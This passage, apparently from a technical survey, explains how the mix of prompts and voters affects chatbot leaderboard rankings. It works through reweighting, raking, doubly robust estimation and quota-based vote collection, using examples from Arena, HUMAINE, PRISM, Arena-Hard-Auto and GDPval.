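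Avelar Menendez and colleagues also examined an older set of about 55,000 votes, which doesn't establish that some models are better with long prompts. The estimated order of five models changed as prompts became longer, but for prompts above 1,127 tokens (words or parts of words), each of the five could have had any rank from first to last. A chart of the estimates alone would have hidden this uncertainty.

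### When the mix hardly matters

Some rankings barely change when the mix of topics does. In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) tested seven models on building interactive data dashboards and included human-made dashboards as an eighth competitor. An AI judge compared the results on 120 tasks from a benchmark that covers 14 topics. In a separate check, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 80% of pairs.

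When Wang and Deng gave every topic equal weight, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed places, and their confidence intervals overlapped. When Wang and Deng left out one topic at a time, no competitor moved more than two places, and at least 26 of the 28 pairs stayed in the same order.

They also measured how much a smaller sample changes the ranking, using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Rankings from random samples of 25 tasks had an average $\tau$ of 0.81 with the full ranking, and those from samples of 100 tasks had 0.945. Someone who saw only the 25-task rankings might have concluded that the models' strengths varied by topic, when the samples differed only by chance.

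This stability is unsurprising because every task required a dashboard, and a dashboard about football takes much the same skills as one about house prices. Arena's prompts vary far more, so its ranking could be much more sensitive to the mix of prompts.

*LivingArena* (2026) is a better test because it covers six domains. Language models question each other and normally choose the domain themselves. Giving the domains equal weight instead produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.976 with the original, and no model moved more than one place. Yet the rankings in single domains differed substantially.

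These findings are compatible because a model's strong and weak domains partly cancel out when averaged. Rankings therefore change little from one broad mix of domains to another, but can change a lot from a broad mix to a single domain.

*CoEval* (2026) shows how an average across domains can mislead someone who needs a model for only one. AI judges ranked six models on clinical reasoning, code explanation, legal analysis and math. A Gemini Flash model had the best average but came first only in legal analysis. GPT-4o mini came first in clinical reasoning and code explanation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in math. The test was small, with six models and no human voters, but a clinic that relied on the average would have missed the model the judges ranked first in clinical reasoning.

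## Reweighting votes to match a target mix

Arena's ranking averages over the questions its visitors happened to ask. A clinic can adapt it by giving more weight to published votes on questions like its own and computing the ranking again. Pollsters do much the same when they count each young respondent as more than one because too few young people answered a survey. Reweighting needs no new votes, but it relies on assumptions that the votes alone can't confirm.

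### From domain labels to a new ranking

The procedure has five steps:

1. Label the domain of every prompt that received a vote.
2. Set the target share $q^*(x)$ of each domain.
3. Divide it by the observed share $q(x)$ to get the domain's importance weight, $w(x) = q^*(x)/q(x)$.
4. Refit the Bradley-Terry model with each vote multiplied by its weight.
5. Compute confidence intervals with a formula that takes the weights into account.

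If the target shares come from a sample of the clinic's own prompts, the same classifier should label both that sample and the crowd's prompts. LMArena's old and new labeling models differed by a factor of two in how many prompts they counted as instruction following, and a mismatch like that would make that category's weight wrong by the same factor.

The table applies the procedure to the 10,000 votes on models A and B.

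| Domain | Votes | Target share | Weight | Weighted votes | A's weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4,000 | 10% | 0.25 | 1,000 | 620 |
| Information | 3,500 | 60% | 1.71 | 6,000 | 2,760 |
| Writing | 2,500 | 30% | 1.20 | 3,000 | 1,320 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **100%** | | **10,000** | **4,700** |

A's win rate falls from 51.9% to 47.0%, the correct value for everyday use.

With more than two models, the weight enters the fit as one more factor. LMSYS already divided each vote by the probability of drawing its pair, so the new scores are

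$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s} \sum_{t} \frac{w(x_t)}{P(A_t)}\,\ell(H_t, p_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the domain of the prompt in battle $t$.

One set of weights is enough only if every pair of models faced the same mix of prompts, which may not be true when votes come from different periods. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, A scored higher than B only because 60% of prompts were about coding when A met model C, compared with 20% when B did. If the target mix has 30% coding and both periods supplied equally many votes, weights computed from the pooled votes give A a 54.9% win rate over C and B only 51.7%, so the order is still wrong. Weights computed separately for each pair correct the order, giving A 53.0% and B 53.6%.

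For the intervals, LMSYS chose "sandwich" standard errors, which use the actual deviations of the votes from the fitted model. With two models and no repeat voters, the formula is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,(y_i - \hat\theta)^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if A won battle $i$ and 0 if it lost, and $\hat\theta$ is A's weighted win rate. In the example the standard error is 0.59 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 45.8% to 48.2%.

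Software that treats a weight of 1.71 as 1.71 separate votes would get 0.50 points instead, which is too small. Multiplying all the weights by 100 would also make its interval ten times narrower, although that adds no information. The sandwich formula's answer would not change.

### What the weights cost

The interval is wider because the weights use the votes unevenly. The 4,000 coding votes now count for 1,000, while 3,500 information votes have to stand in for 6,000. The variance grows with the average squared weight, which is $\sum_x q(x)\,w(x)^2 = \sum_x q^*(x)^2/q(x)$. Dividing the number of votes by this average gives the effective sample size:

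$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_x q^*(x)^2/q(x)} = \frac{10{,}000}{0.025 + 1.029 + 0.360} \approx 7{,}070$$

Weighting is worthwhile here, even though it reduces precision by the equivalent of almost 3,000 votes. Without weights, bias made the same 10,000 votes only as useful as about 100 unbiased votes for answering a question about everyday use.

Narrow targets reduce the effective sample size more. If a company's customers write only in Turkish, and Turkish prompts make up 2% of 10,000 votes, the company would give those votes a weight of 50 and all others a weight of zero. Its effective sample size would be 200, the number of Turkish votes. Filtering a leaderboard to one category is therefore an extreme case of reweighting.

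### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification reaches the same result without weighting individual votes. It computes A's win rate within each domain and averages those rates, using the target shares as weights: 0.10 × 62% + 0.60 × 46% + 0.30 × 44% = 47.0%.

In a Bradley-Terry ranking, averaging win rates across topics can give a different result from averaging scores. In the earlier example, where half the prompts were about Python games and half about films, GPT-4's average win rate over Llama 2 70B was 75%, or a lead of 191 points. Averaging its leads on the two topics would give 304 points, which implies a win rate of 85%. The average win rate is easier to interpret because it is how often a user would prefer GPT-4's answer. For A and B, the two methods give almost the same result because no domain is as one-sided.

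Sometimes the target is only partly known. A company may know that 10% of its prompts are about coding and that half are in English, but not how many of the coding prompts are in English. Raking reweights the votes to match one known share at a time and repeats until all the shares match.

Suppose 40% of the votes are on coding prompts and 70% are on English ones, and the target is 10% coding and 50% English. Raking first multiplies the weights of the coding votes by 0.25 and the others by 1.5, which brings coding to 10% but leaves English at 67.5%. It then scales English down to 50%, which pushes coding slightly off target, to 9.4%. After another round or two, both shares match the target.

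| Type of prompt | Share of votes | Share after raking | Another mix with the same totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, English | 30% | 5.9% | 10% |
| Coding, other languages | 10% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Other topics, English | 40% | 44.1% | 40% |
| Other topics, other languages | 20% | 45.9% | 50% |

The last column could describe a company whose programmers all write in English while its customers mostly don't. Its totals for coding and for English are the same as those of the raked votes, so the totals alone don't determine the mix. Raking also relies on the assumption that topic and language are related in the target as they are in the votes. In the votes, the odds that a prompt is in English are 1.5 times as high for coding as for other topics, and raking preserves this ratio.

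### Where reweighting fails

The corrected 47.0% is right only if the votes within each domain resemble the target, every target domain appears among the votes, and the target shares are correct.

Votes within a domain can easily fail to resemble the target, as coding shows. Reweighting multiplies every coding vote by the same number, so it doesn't change the mix of questions within coding. If half of an arena's coding votes were on basic Python, where GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 65% of the time, and half were on games, where it won 97%, its average win rate would be 81%. A company that writes only database queries would get that same 81% even if it put all the weight on coding, although GPT-4 won 73% on such queries.

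Finer labels would help if Arena had enough votes on database queries. But a company's programmers often have a model edit several files and run the tests in a large private codebase. A vote on a request for a small game doesn't measure how well a model does that work, however finely the votes are labeled.

The judges can differ too. A visitor may vote for the game that looks better, while an engineer at the company has to maintain the code. On Showdown, software engineers' votes on coding differed from other people's. In the earlier example, A's win rate on coding was 10 percentage points too high for the target, so the error grows from 1 point when coding is 10% of the target to 8 points when it is 80%.

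Reweighting requires votes from every domain in the target mix, a condition called overlap. If nobody has voted on prompts about drug doses, their observed share is zero, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. The votes can then only narrow A's overall win rate to a range. Suppose drug doses make up 10% of a hospital's prompts and A wins 47% of the rest. A's overall win rate could be anything from 42.3%, if it lost every question about doses, to 52.3%, if it won them all.

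Errors in the target shares change the reweighted win rate. In the example, each percentage point of the target that moves from information to coding raises A's win rate by 0.16 points, so A would pull ahead if coding's true share were above about 29% rather than the assumed 10%. Random sampling error matters less, since shares estimated from 400 randomly chosen prompts would contribute a standard error of only 0.25 points to A's win rate. Deciding which prompts belong in the target is a separate question.

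### Weights without fixed domains

Weighting by domain gives every prompt in a domain the same weight. An alternative is to give each prompt its own weight, equal to how common such prompts are in the target mix divided by how common they are among the votes. Statisticians call this weight a density ratio.

A classifier can estimate each prompt's weight. The analyst collects equal numbers of prompts from the votes and from the target, converts them to embeddings, and trains the classifier to predict which collection each prompt came from. If the classifier gives a probability $c$ that a prompt came from the target, that prompt's weight is $c/(1-c)$. In the three-domain example, a coding prompt would have a 20% chance of coming from the target, so its weight would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, the same as before.

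When the classifier is nearly certain, small errors in its probabilities cause large errors in the weights. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.995 gives 199. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that a classifier can be good at telling two collections apart without its probabilities being accurate.

Alternatively, they learn the weights directly by training a neural network to represent a weight function $\beta$. The training minimizes the average of $\beta^2$ over the votes minus twice the average of $\beta$ over the target prompts. For coding in the example, the quantity to minimize is $0.40\beta^2 - 0.20\beta$, which is smallest at $\beta = 0.25$. This method estimates the density ratio without dividing one estimated probability by another.

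Another remedy is to trim the largest weights, which reduces random error but brings back some of the bias. Suppose a target mix is half Turkish, but only 2% of 10,000 votes are in Turkish. Each Turkish vote then gets a weight of 25, and the effective sample size is about 780. Capping the weight at 10 raises the effective sample size to about 2,170, but Turkish then makes up only 29% of the weighted votes.

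A study can also limit the weights by design. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) sorts Arena prompts into 30 clusters and, in one experiment, changes each cluster's weight by at most a factor of 5. If no weight exceeds 5 and the average is 1, the effective sample size is at least a fifth of the number of votes. Even so, a cluster can have few votes. The experiment used five of the 52 models, with a minimum of only five comparisons per model in each cluster.

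### Doubly robust estimation

Weights are one way to reach the target. Another is to train a model that predicts who will win on each prompt and average its predictions over the target's prompts. Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts from the average prediction and corrects it with the errors that the predictor made on actual votes, weighted to match the target:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{target}} \hat\mu(x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{votes}} w(x_i)\,\big(y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)\big)$$

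Here $\hat\mu(x)$ is the predicted chance that A wins on prompt $x$, $m$ is the number of target prompts, and $n$ is the number of votes.

Suppose a mediocre predictor gives A 55% on coding, 50% on information and 45% on writing, when the true rates are 62%, 46% and 44%. The table shows what happens when the predictor, the weights or both are wrong. The wrong weights all equal 1, so there is no reweighting.

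| Predictor | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 49.0% | −2.0 points | 47.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 47.0% | 0 | 47.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49.0% | +1.2 points | 50.2% |

The estimate is correct if either part is, which explains the name. If both are wrong, the correction can make the estimate less accurate, as in the last row, where the uncorrected prediction of 49.0% was closer to the truth.

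The remaining error is found by multiplying the error in each domain's share by the error in its prediction, then adding up the results. Halving both kinds of error therefore cuts the remaining error to a quarter. This makes the method attractive with machine learning, where neither the shares nor the predictions are likely to be exactly right. Analysts usually train the predictor on some of the votes and compute the correction from others, because a predictor's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small.

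Guerdan and colleagues tested the approach on ratings of chatbot answers from two datasets, PRISM and DICES. For PRISM, GPT-5 rated helpfulness, and the researchers used conversations on controversial topics to estimate the average rating of unguided conversations. For DICES, people had rated the safety of 300 conversations, and the researchers used conversations with one type of harm to estimate the average rating of conversations with several. The predictor also had access to imitation AI ratings, which the researchers made by adding errors to the original ratings. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true average.

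| Method | PRISM error (scale 1–100) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (scale 1–4) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate estimates | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Using estimated weights alone was much worse than making no correction, probably because the weights didn't average 1. If ratings average 70 and the weights average 0.65, the estimate drops to about 45. Dividing by the sum of the weights would prevent this problem. It affects the doubly robust estimate less, because there the weights multiply only the prediction errors, which are much smaller than the ratings.

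### Applying the correction to rankings

In a ranking, two models may never have been compared directly. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by linking them through chains of common opponents. If A and B have each been compared with C, the error in the predicted gap between A and B equals the error for A and C plus the error for C and B. Votes from those two matchups can therefore correct the prediction for A and B.

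With many models there are many such chains, and the method averages over them using a random walk from A to B. The walk is more likely to step between evenly matched models, since their votes contain more information. The method measures this information as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. It is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is as precise as possible in large samples. They also found a shortcut that needs one number per model instead of one per pair. For the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard, that would mean 427 numbers for each prompt instead of about 91,000.

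Multiplying the corrections by the density ratio, which is a prompt's density in the target mix divided by its density among the votes, makes the ranking reflect the target mix. The theory requires this ratio to stay within a fixed limit, so it excludes targets with prompts that never appear among the votes.

A test of reweighting used multiple-choice questions in medicine and biology. Five models, from Alpaca to GPT-4o, answered 100 questions in each of five subjects, and GPT-4 picked the better answer in each comparison. When weighted, the questions on clinical knowledge closely reproduced the results for college medicine, but without weighting they did not. The same method failed for medical genetics, where the weighted results differed noticeably from the real ones.

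A plot of the embeddings showed the reason. The clinical and college questions covered much the same area, while the genetics questions lay partly elsewhere. Anyone planning to reweight votes can make such a plot first. However, the experiment is a small test of prompts because it had only 100 clinical questions to reweight. Each pair of models answered every question 100 times, which made the results for those questions very precise but didn't add more questions. The experiment also used no human votes.

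*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of correction to a different imbalance. On certain prompts, some pairs of models receive votes more often than others, and the paper's method, DMLRank, gives more weight to the rarely observed combinations of prompt and model pair. DMLRank averages over the prompts in the data, so it doesn't by itself adjust the ranking to match a company's mix of prompts.

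Their simulations show how much the correction matters for confidence intervals. The uncorrected method in the table averages a predictor's output and stops there.

| Ranking score | Prompts | Uncorrected error | Uncorrected coverage | Corrected error | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 1,000 | 0.38 | 17% | 0.15 | 94% |
| Average win rate | 3,000 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.05 | 97% |
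| Bradley-Terry | 1,000 | 0.62 | 9% | 0.25 | 90% |
| Bradley-Terry | 3,000 | 0.22 | 5% | 0.08 | 90% |

More data reduced the uncorrected error but didn't improve coverage, because the intervals shrank too. In real Arena data with 20 models and 32,980 prompts, the correction changed the scores only modestly, but the uncorrected intervals had almost no width, as if the scores were known exactly.

Frauen and colleagues warn that no such correction works if votes are missing for reasons the data don't record. If Arena's visitors tend to leave when both answers are poor, weights based on the prompt can't recover the votes they would have cast.

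### When overlap is weak

Overlap can be too weak to be useful even when no domain is missing. Suppose one type of prompt makes up 10% of the target but only 1 in 100,000 votes, so each vote on it gets a weight of 10,000. A set of 10,000 votes has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. All the weights will then be about 0.9, and the effective sample size will look almost perfect. If one such prompt does appear, that single vote will account for more than half of the total weight.

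The effective sample size can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the weights of the collected votes. The average weight is more informative because it should be close to 1, so an average of 0.9 suggests that a tenth of the target mix is missing from the votes.

In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied weak overlap in the related problem of estimating a new model's win rate from votes on an older model's answers. The prompts come from the same source, but the answers differ. Density ratios for long texts easily become extreme. If the new model is 5% less likely than the older model to choose each of 200 words, the ratio for the whole answer is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004.

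In the simulations with weak overlap, most ratios were close to zero, so the weighted correction did almost nothing and the doubly robust estimate kept most of the predictor's error. Occasionally a huge weight threw the estimate far off. At the largest shifts, the correction was nearly identical in most of the 200 runs, probably because most runs missed the rare, heavily weighted cases rather than because the estimate was stable.

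Reweighting is also more accurate when it goes from broad data to a narrow target than the reverse. The doubly robust estimate had an average error of 0.29 when the target was half as spread out as the data, and 2.14 when it was twice as spread out. By the same logic, reweighting votes from a varied public arena to rank models for one company should work better than reweighting votes from a panel of programmers to rank models for everyday use.

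OTROPE chooses weights that add up to 1 and bring the rated examples as close as possible to the target examples in embedding space, without using density ratios. This works if the predictor makes similar errors on similar texts. Xiang and colleagues compared the methods on human votes from Arena and on RewardBench 2, another preference dataset. The table gives the average error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

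| Model to evaluate | Weights alone | Predictor with unweighted correction | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Arena) | 41.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Arena) | 27.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | 27.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 |

The weights in the first and third columns of results came from a classifier. They barely improved on an unweighted correction, and for GPT-4 they did slightly worse. OTROPE had the smallest error in all three cases, but the ordinary doubly robust estimate beat it for GPT-4 with simpler embeddings and a different predictor.

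Xiang and colleagues also checked overlap directly. For each target example, they divided the distance to the nearest rated example by the distance to the nearest other target example. A ratio near 1 means the ratings cover that part of the target well. The average distances gave a ratio of 0.98 on Arena and nearly 6 on RewardBench 2, where errors were generally larger. But weights alone also failed badly on Arena, so good overlap, though necessary for reweighting, doesn't guarantee that a classifier will find the right weights.

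### Shifts in content and shifts in raters

Weights can also depend on who is voting. Guerdan and colleagues varied content and raters separately in DICES to see which moved the data further from the target. They changed the rater mix from the dataset's own to US census shares, which raised the share aged 45 or over from 24% to 42% and lowered the share with a college degree from 65% to 38%. Changing the types of harm in the conversations made a larger difference to the distance between the two samples.

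This is weak evidence that content matters more for a ranking. The distance measures how different the samples look, not how much the ratings change, and it depends on how the researchers turned texts and people into numbers. A modest shift in age could change the ratings a great deal if older and younger people preferred different answers.

Showdown's votes are more direct evidence that raters matter, since prompt topic accounted for only about half of the non-random difference between professions. A company can reweight Arena's votes by topic but not by occupation, because the vote data doesn't include it.

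## Collecting votes by quota or on assigned questions

Organizers collecting new votes can set the mix of prompts beforehand instead of correcting it afterward by reweighting. In stratified collection, they divide prompts or people into strata, decide how many votes each stratum needs, and collect votes until every stratum reaches its quota. In a stricter approach, they write or select the questions and ask people only to judge the answers.

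### How many votes each domain needs

A domain needs many votes if it makes up much of the target mix, or if its outcomes are hard to predict. For a total of $n$ votes, the most precise estimate of A's win rate over B comes from giving domain $x$

$$n_x = n \times \frac{q^*(x)\,\sigma(x)}{\sum_z q^*(z)\,\sigma(z)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\theta(x)\,(1-\theta(x))}$$

votes. Here $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of a single vote. It is 0.5 when the models are evenly matched and falls toward zero as one of them wins nearly every time. This is called Neyman allocation, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The table applies it to the three-domain example.

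| Domain | Target share | A's win rate | Standard deviation | Best quota | Votes without quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10% | 62% | 0.485 | 978 | 4,000 |
| Information | 60% | 46% | 0.498 | 6,023 | 3,500 |
| Writing | 30% | 44% | 0.496 | 2,999 | 2,500 |

The standard deviations hardly differ, so the best quotas are roughly 1,000, 6,000 and 3,000, in proportion to the target shares. They give a 95% interval from 46.0% to 48.0%. Matching that precision with the original mix of prompts would take about 14,100 reweighted votes.

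This advantage depends on being able to ask for the kinds of prompts that are needed. Suppose a public site instead stops counting coding votes once it has 1,000. Only 35% of its prompts are requests for information, so it needs about 17,100 votes in total to get 6,000 on those requests. It keeps 10,000 votes and discards about 7,100 in categories that are already full. Keeping all 17,100 and reweighting them would be as good as collecting about 12,100 votes by quota.

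Neyman allocation differs from the target shares when votes are more lopsided in one domain than in another. In the small LMSYS test, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of Python game prompts and 53% of film prompts. For a target split evenly between the two, Neyman allocation assigns 255 of 1,000 votes to games and 745 to films. The standard error of GPT-4's overall win rate is then 1.06 percentage points, compared with 1.18 for 500 votes on each. Reversing the quotas by mistake would raise it to 1.59.

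In practice, the organizer has to guess the standard deviations, because they depend on votes that nobody has cast yet. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested such guesses on 2,870 Arena battles in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026). They hid the votes, had an AI judge predict each one, and grouped battles with similar predictions into strata. They then revealed a quarter of the votes and measured how far the resulting average was from the true one.

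Grouping the battles into strata, with quotas proportional to each stratum's size, reduced the squared error. Without strata, the error was 7% or 16% higher, depending on the judge. Uneven quotas based on the judge's confidence made almost no further difference, changing the error by between −0.2% and +3.9%.

On another dataset, about whether cited sources support an answer, the effect of uneven quotas on the error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the AI scorer's predictions for one group of answers were almost certain, so the rule cut that group's quota from 25 labels to 5. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, so the group needed far more than 5 labels.

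Liu and colleagues recommend proportional quotas as a starting point. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) gives the same advice for image models, and warns that Neyman allocation can substantially increase the variance when the predictions behind it are poor. Another reason for a leaderboard to use the target shares is that each pair of models has its own best quotas, so no single set can suit every pair.

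### HUMAINE's quotas for people

Petrova and colleagues set demographic quotas for participants in HUMAINE, their comparison of 28 models. They work at Prolific, which recruited the 23,404 participants. The 22 strata, each specific to the US or the UK, consist of six groups by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation. A Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belongs to three strata and could take part once for each. Each stratum supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons.

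Participants earned £9 an hour and typically spent 15 minutes. They had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. Both models received the same messages, which kept the two conversations comparable, although a follow-up that suits one answer may not suit the other. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly. Participants were removed after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of them.

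At the end, participants chose an overall winner and compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust and safety. They could declare a tie on any of these.

The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model. Model $i$ has a general score $s_i$, plus an adjustment $u_i$ for the person judging it. The adjustment is the sum of separate adjustments for that person's age, ethnic and political groups. The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ is

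$$\eta = (s_i - s_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_i - u_j)$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the three adjustments combined on the same scale as a single adjustment. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss are proportional to $e^{\eta}$, $\nu$ and $e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ measures how often people declare ties on that question. The model is hierarchical, so it estimates from the data how much groups generally differ and pulls each group's adjustments toward zero accordingly. This keeps a few unusual votes from producing a large adjustment.

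Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments, weighting them by US and UK census shares, a form of post-stratification. They then calculated each model's expected total points from one comparison with each of the other 27, counting a tie as half a point.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A version of DeepSeek V3 was second. Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed, too close together to separate. The order also depended on the question, as Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for communication style.

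| Participants grouped by | Average difference from a model's overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

The ranking of Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, varied with voters' age. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those 55 and over.

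Many models below the top few had nearly equal scores, so chance alone would move them a place or two. That could explain much of the 1.3 and 1.5, but it is less likely to explain the 2.8, because the age groups didn't have noticeably fewer votes than the others.

The model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this on tie rates. In the US, combinations of age and political group accounted for only 7% of the variation between groups, but in the UK, combinations of political and ethnic group accounted for 50%. Some of the UK combinations had as few as 26 observations.

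### What quotas for people leave open

HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, so Petrova and colleagues observed the mix of prompts but didn't control it. Even a panel that matches the census on age, ethnicity and politics can ask almost nothing about code.

This also makes the differences between age groups harder to interpret. If older people ask about different things, a model could rank lower with them because it is weaker on their topics, even if people of all ages would judge the same answer alike. The statistical model has no term for topic, so it would attribute the whole difference to age. Researchers could use HUMAINE's conversation labels to separate the effects of topic and age, much as Gu and colleagues separated topic from profession on Showdown.

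Census shares describe residents rather than users of AI, and the difference can change a ranking. Suppose a model has adjustments of +0.3 among young adults, 0 in middle age and −0.3 among older people, and faces an equally good rival with no adjustments. Ignoring ties, it wins 59% of young people's votes and 41% of older people's. If residents are 30% young, 30% middle-aged and 40% older, it wins 49% overall and ranks below its rival. If users of AI are 50% young, 30% middle-aged and 20% older, it wins 53% and ranks above its rival. (These age shares are invented.) Census weights are right for a question about the whole population, such as which model a government should offer to every citizen.

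HUMAINE's results also suggest that free conversation is a poor way to test some qualities. Participants declared a tie on trust and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. A conversation about last night's match, for example, gives neither model much chance to behave unsafely. Petrova and colleagues suggest studying such qualities in specially designed scenarios, which would give participants less freedom to choose what they discuss.

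### Asking for a kind of question

An organizer can fix the type of question and let people write the questions themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models. They asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived.

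These short instructions changed the mix of prompts considerably. Unguided conversations tended to be about recipes, travel and popular culture. People turned to relationships, job searches and religion when the instructions mentioned values, and to abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict when they were asked for controversy.

The rankings also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and the opposite was true of Claude 2. Differences between participants can't explain this, because each participant contributed equally to all three types in the set that Kirk and colleagues used for ranking. Noise might explain part of it, since each type had only about 2,200 conversations spread over 21 models.

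Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to Arena votes and found that GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena. Different topics are one possible reason, but the participants and their incentives also differed. PRISM also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, which may have removed an advantage of models that write long, detailed answers.

PRISM's mix of conversations is unsuitable for ranking everyday assistants, because two-thirds of them are about values or controversies. But PRISM records the type of every conversation, so a reader can reweight them. The harder problem is that people without a question of the requested type have to invent one. A quota for legal questions, for example, would collect some from people with no legal problem.

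HUMAINE's pilot study went further and assigned 514 participants the same six tasks, including planning a week of meals, following up on a job application and choosing a product to buy. Each task therefore made up exactly a sixth of the mix. Each person used a different model for each task, in random order. Petrova and colleagues used the pilot to decide what to ask participants about the models, and did not compare its ranking with one from free conversations.

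### Question sets selected from crowd data

The 500 prompts in Arena-Hard-Auto come from Arena's users, but not in the proportions in which users submitted them. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt on the seven criteria that Arena uses for hard prompts.

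They discarded prompts that met fewer than six criteria and topics whose prompts met fewer than five on average. They then picked 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, which costs about $20 per model.

This selection fixes the prompt mix, so a surge in "strawberry" riddles can't change it. It also gives every chosen topic 0.4% of the total, whether ten people asked about it or a thousand.

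But Arena-Hard-Auto can't include a topic that Arena's users never raise. Its criteria also reward technical prompts, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while a topic about flirting by text message scored low. Its prompts may therefore be even more technical than Arena's.

The same method works on other collections. Li and colleagues used it to select 250 prompts from 150,000 in WildChat, then compared the results with those from 250 WildChat prompts chosen at random.

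| | Selected prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models with clearly different scores | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Rank correlation with Arena's English leaderboard | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Li and colleagues regard the higher correlation as a sign of quality, which is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce Arena's ranking. But the random prompts are a better sample of what WildChat's users ask. Three-quarters of the pairs still received clearly different scores on them, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the 0.46 correlation. Models may really rank differently on WildChat's usual mix of prompts, or the AI judge may be less reliable on easy ones. People would have to judge the answers to the random prompts to find out which.

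A developer who selects prompts for their agreement with Arena will tend to reproduce Arena's mix, even from another source.

### Questions written to a plan

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of occupations instead of a collection of prompts. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US economic output. From each sector, it includes the five or so occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital, for a total of 44. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work.

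For GDPval's 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared finished work without being told who or what produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. Because the strata come from economic statistics, GDPval covers occupations whose members may never visit a chatbot arena.

The public set has five tasks per occupation, so each occupation counts for 2.3% of the result regardless of how many people work in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations but doesn't weight them by economic output either. A user can reweight the occupations afterward, but five tasks are a small sample of any job.

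GDPval also leaves out work that depends on confidential personal data, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues. Its tasks come with complete instructions, but real requests are often vague. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context. A ranking based on carefully written tasks may therefore favor models that follow precise instructions over those that are good at working out what a vague request means.

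### Does the person who asked judge best?

The main argument for letting voters choose their questions is that they know what they wanted. Someone who asks for a birthday message to a difficult uncle is a better judge than any outside expert of which draft would work.

LMSYS tested the quality of such votes on a random sample of battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the same answers without seeing the models' names. They checked facts online and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, which LMSYS took as confirmation that the votes were of decent quality.

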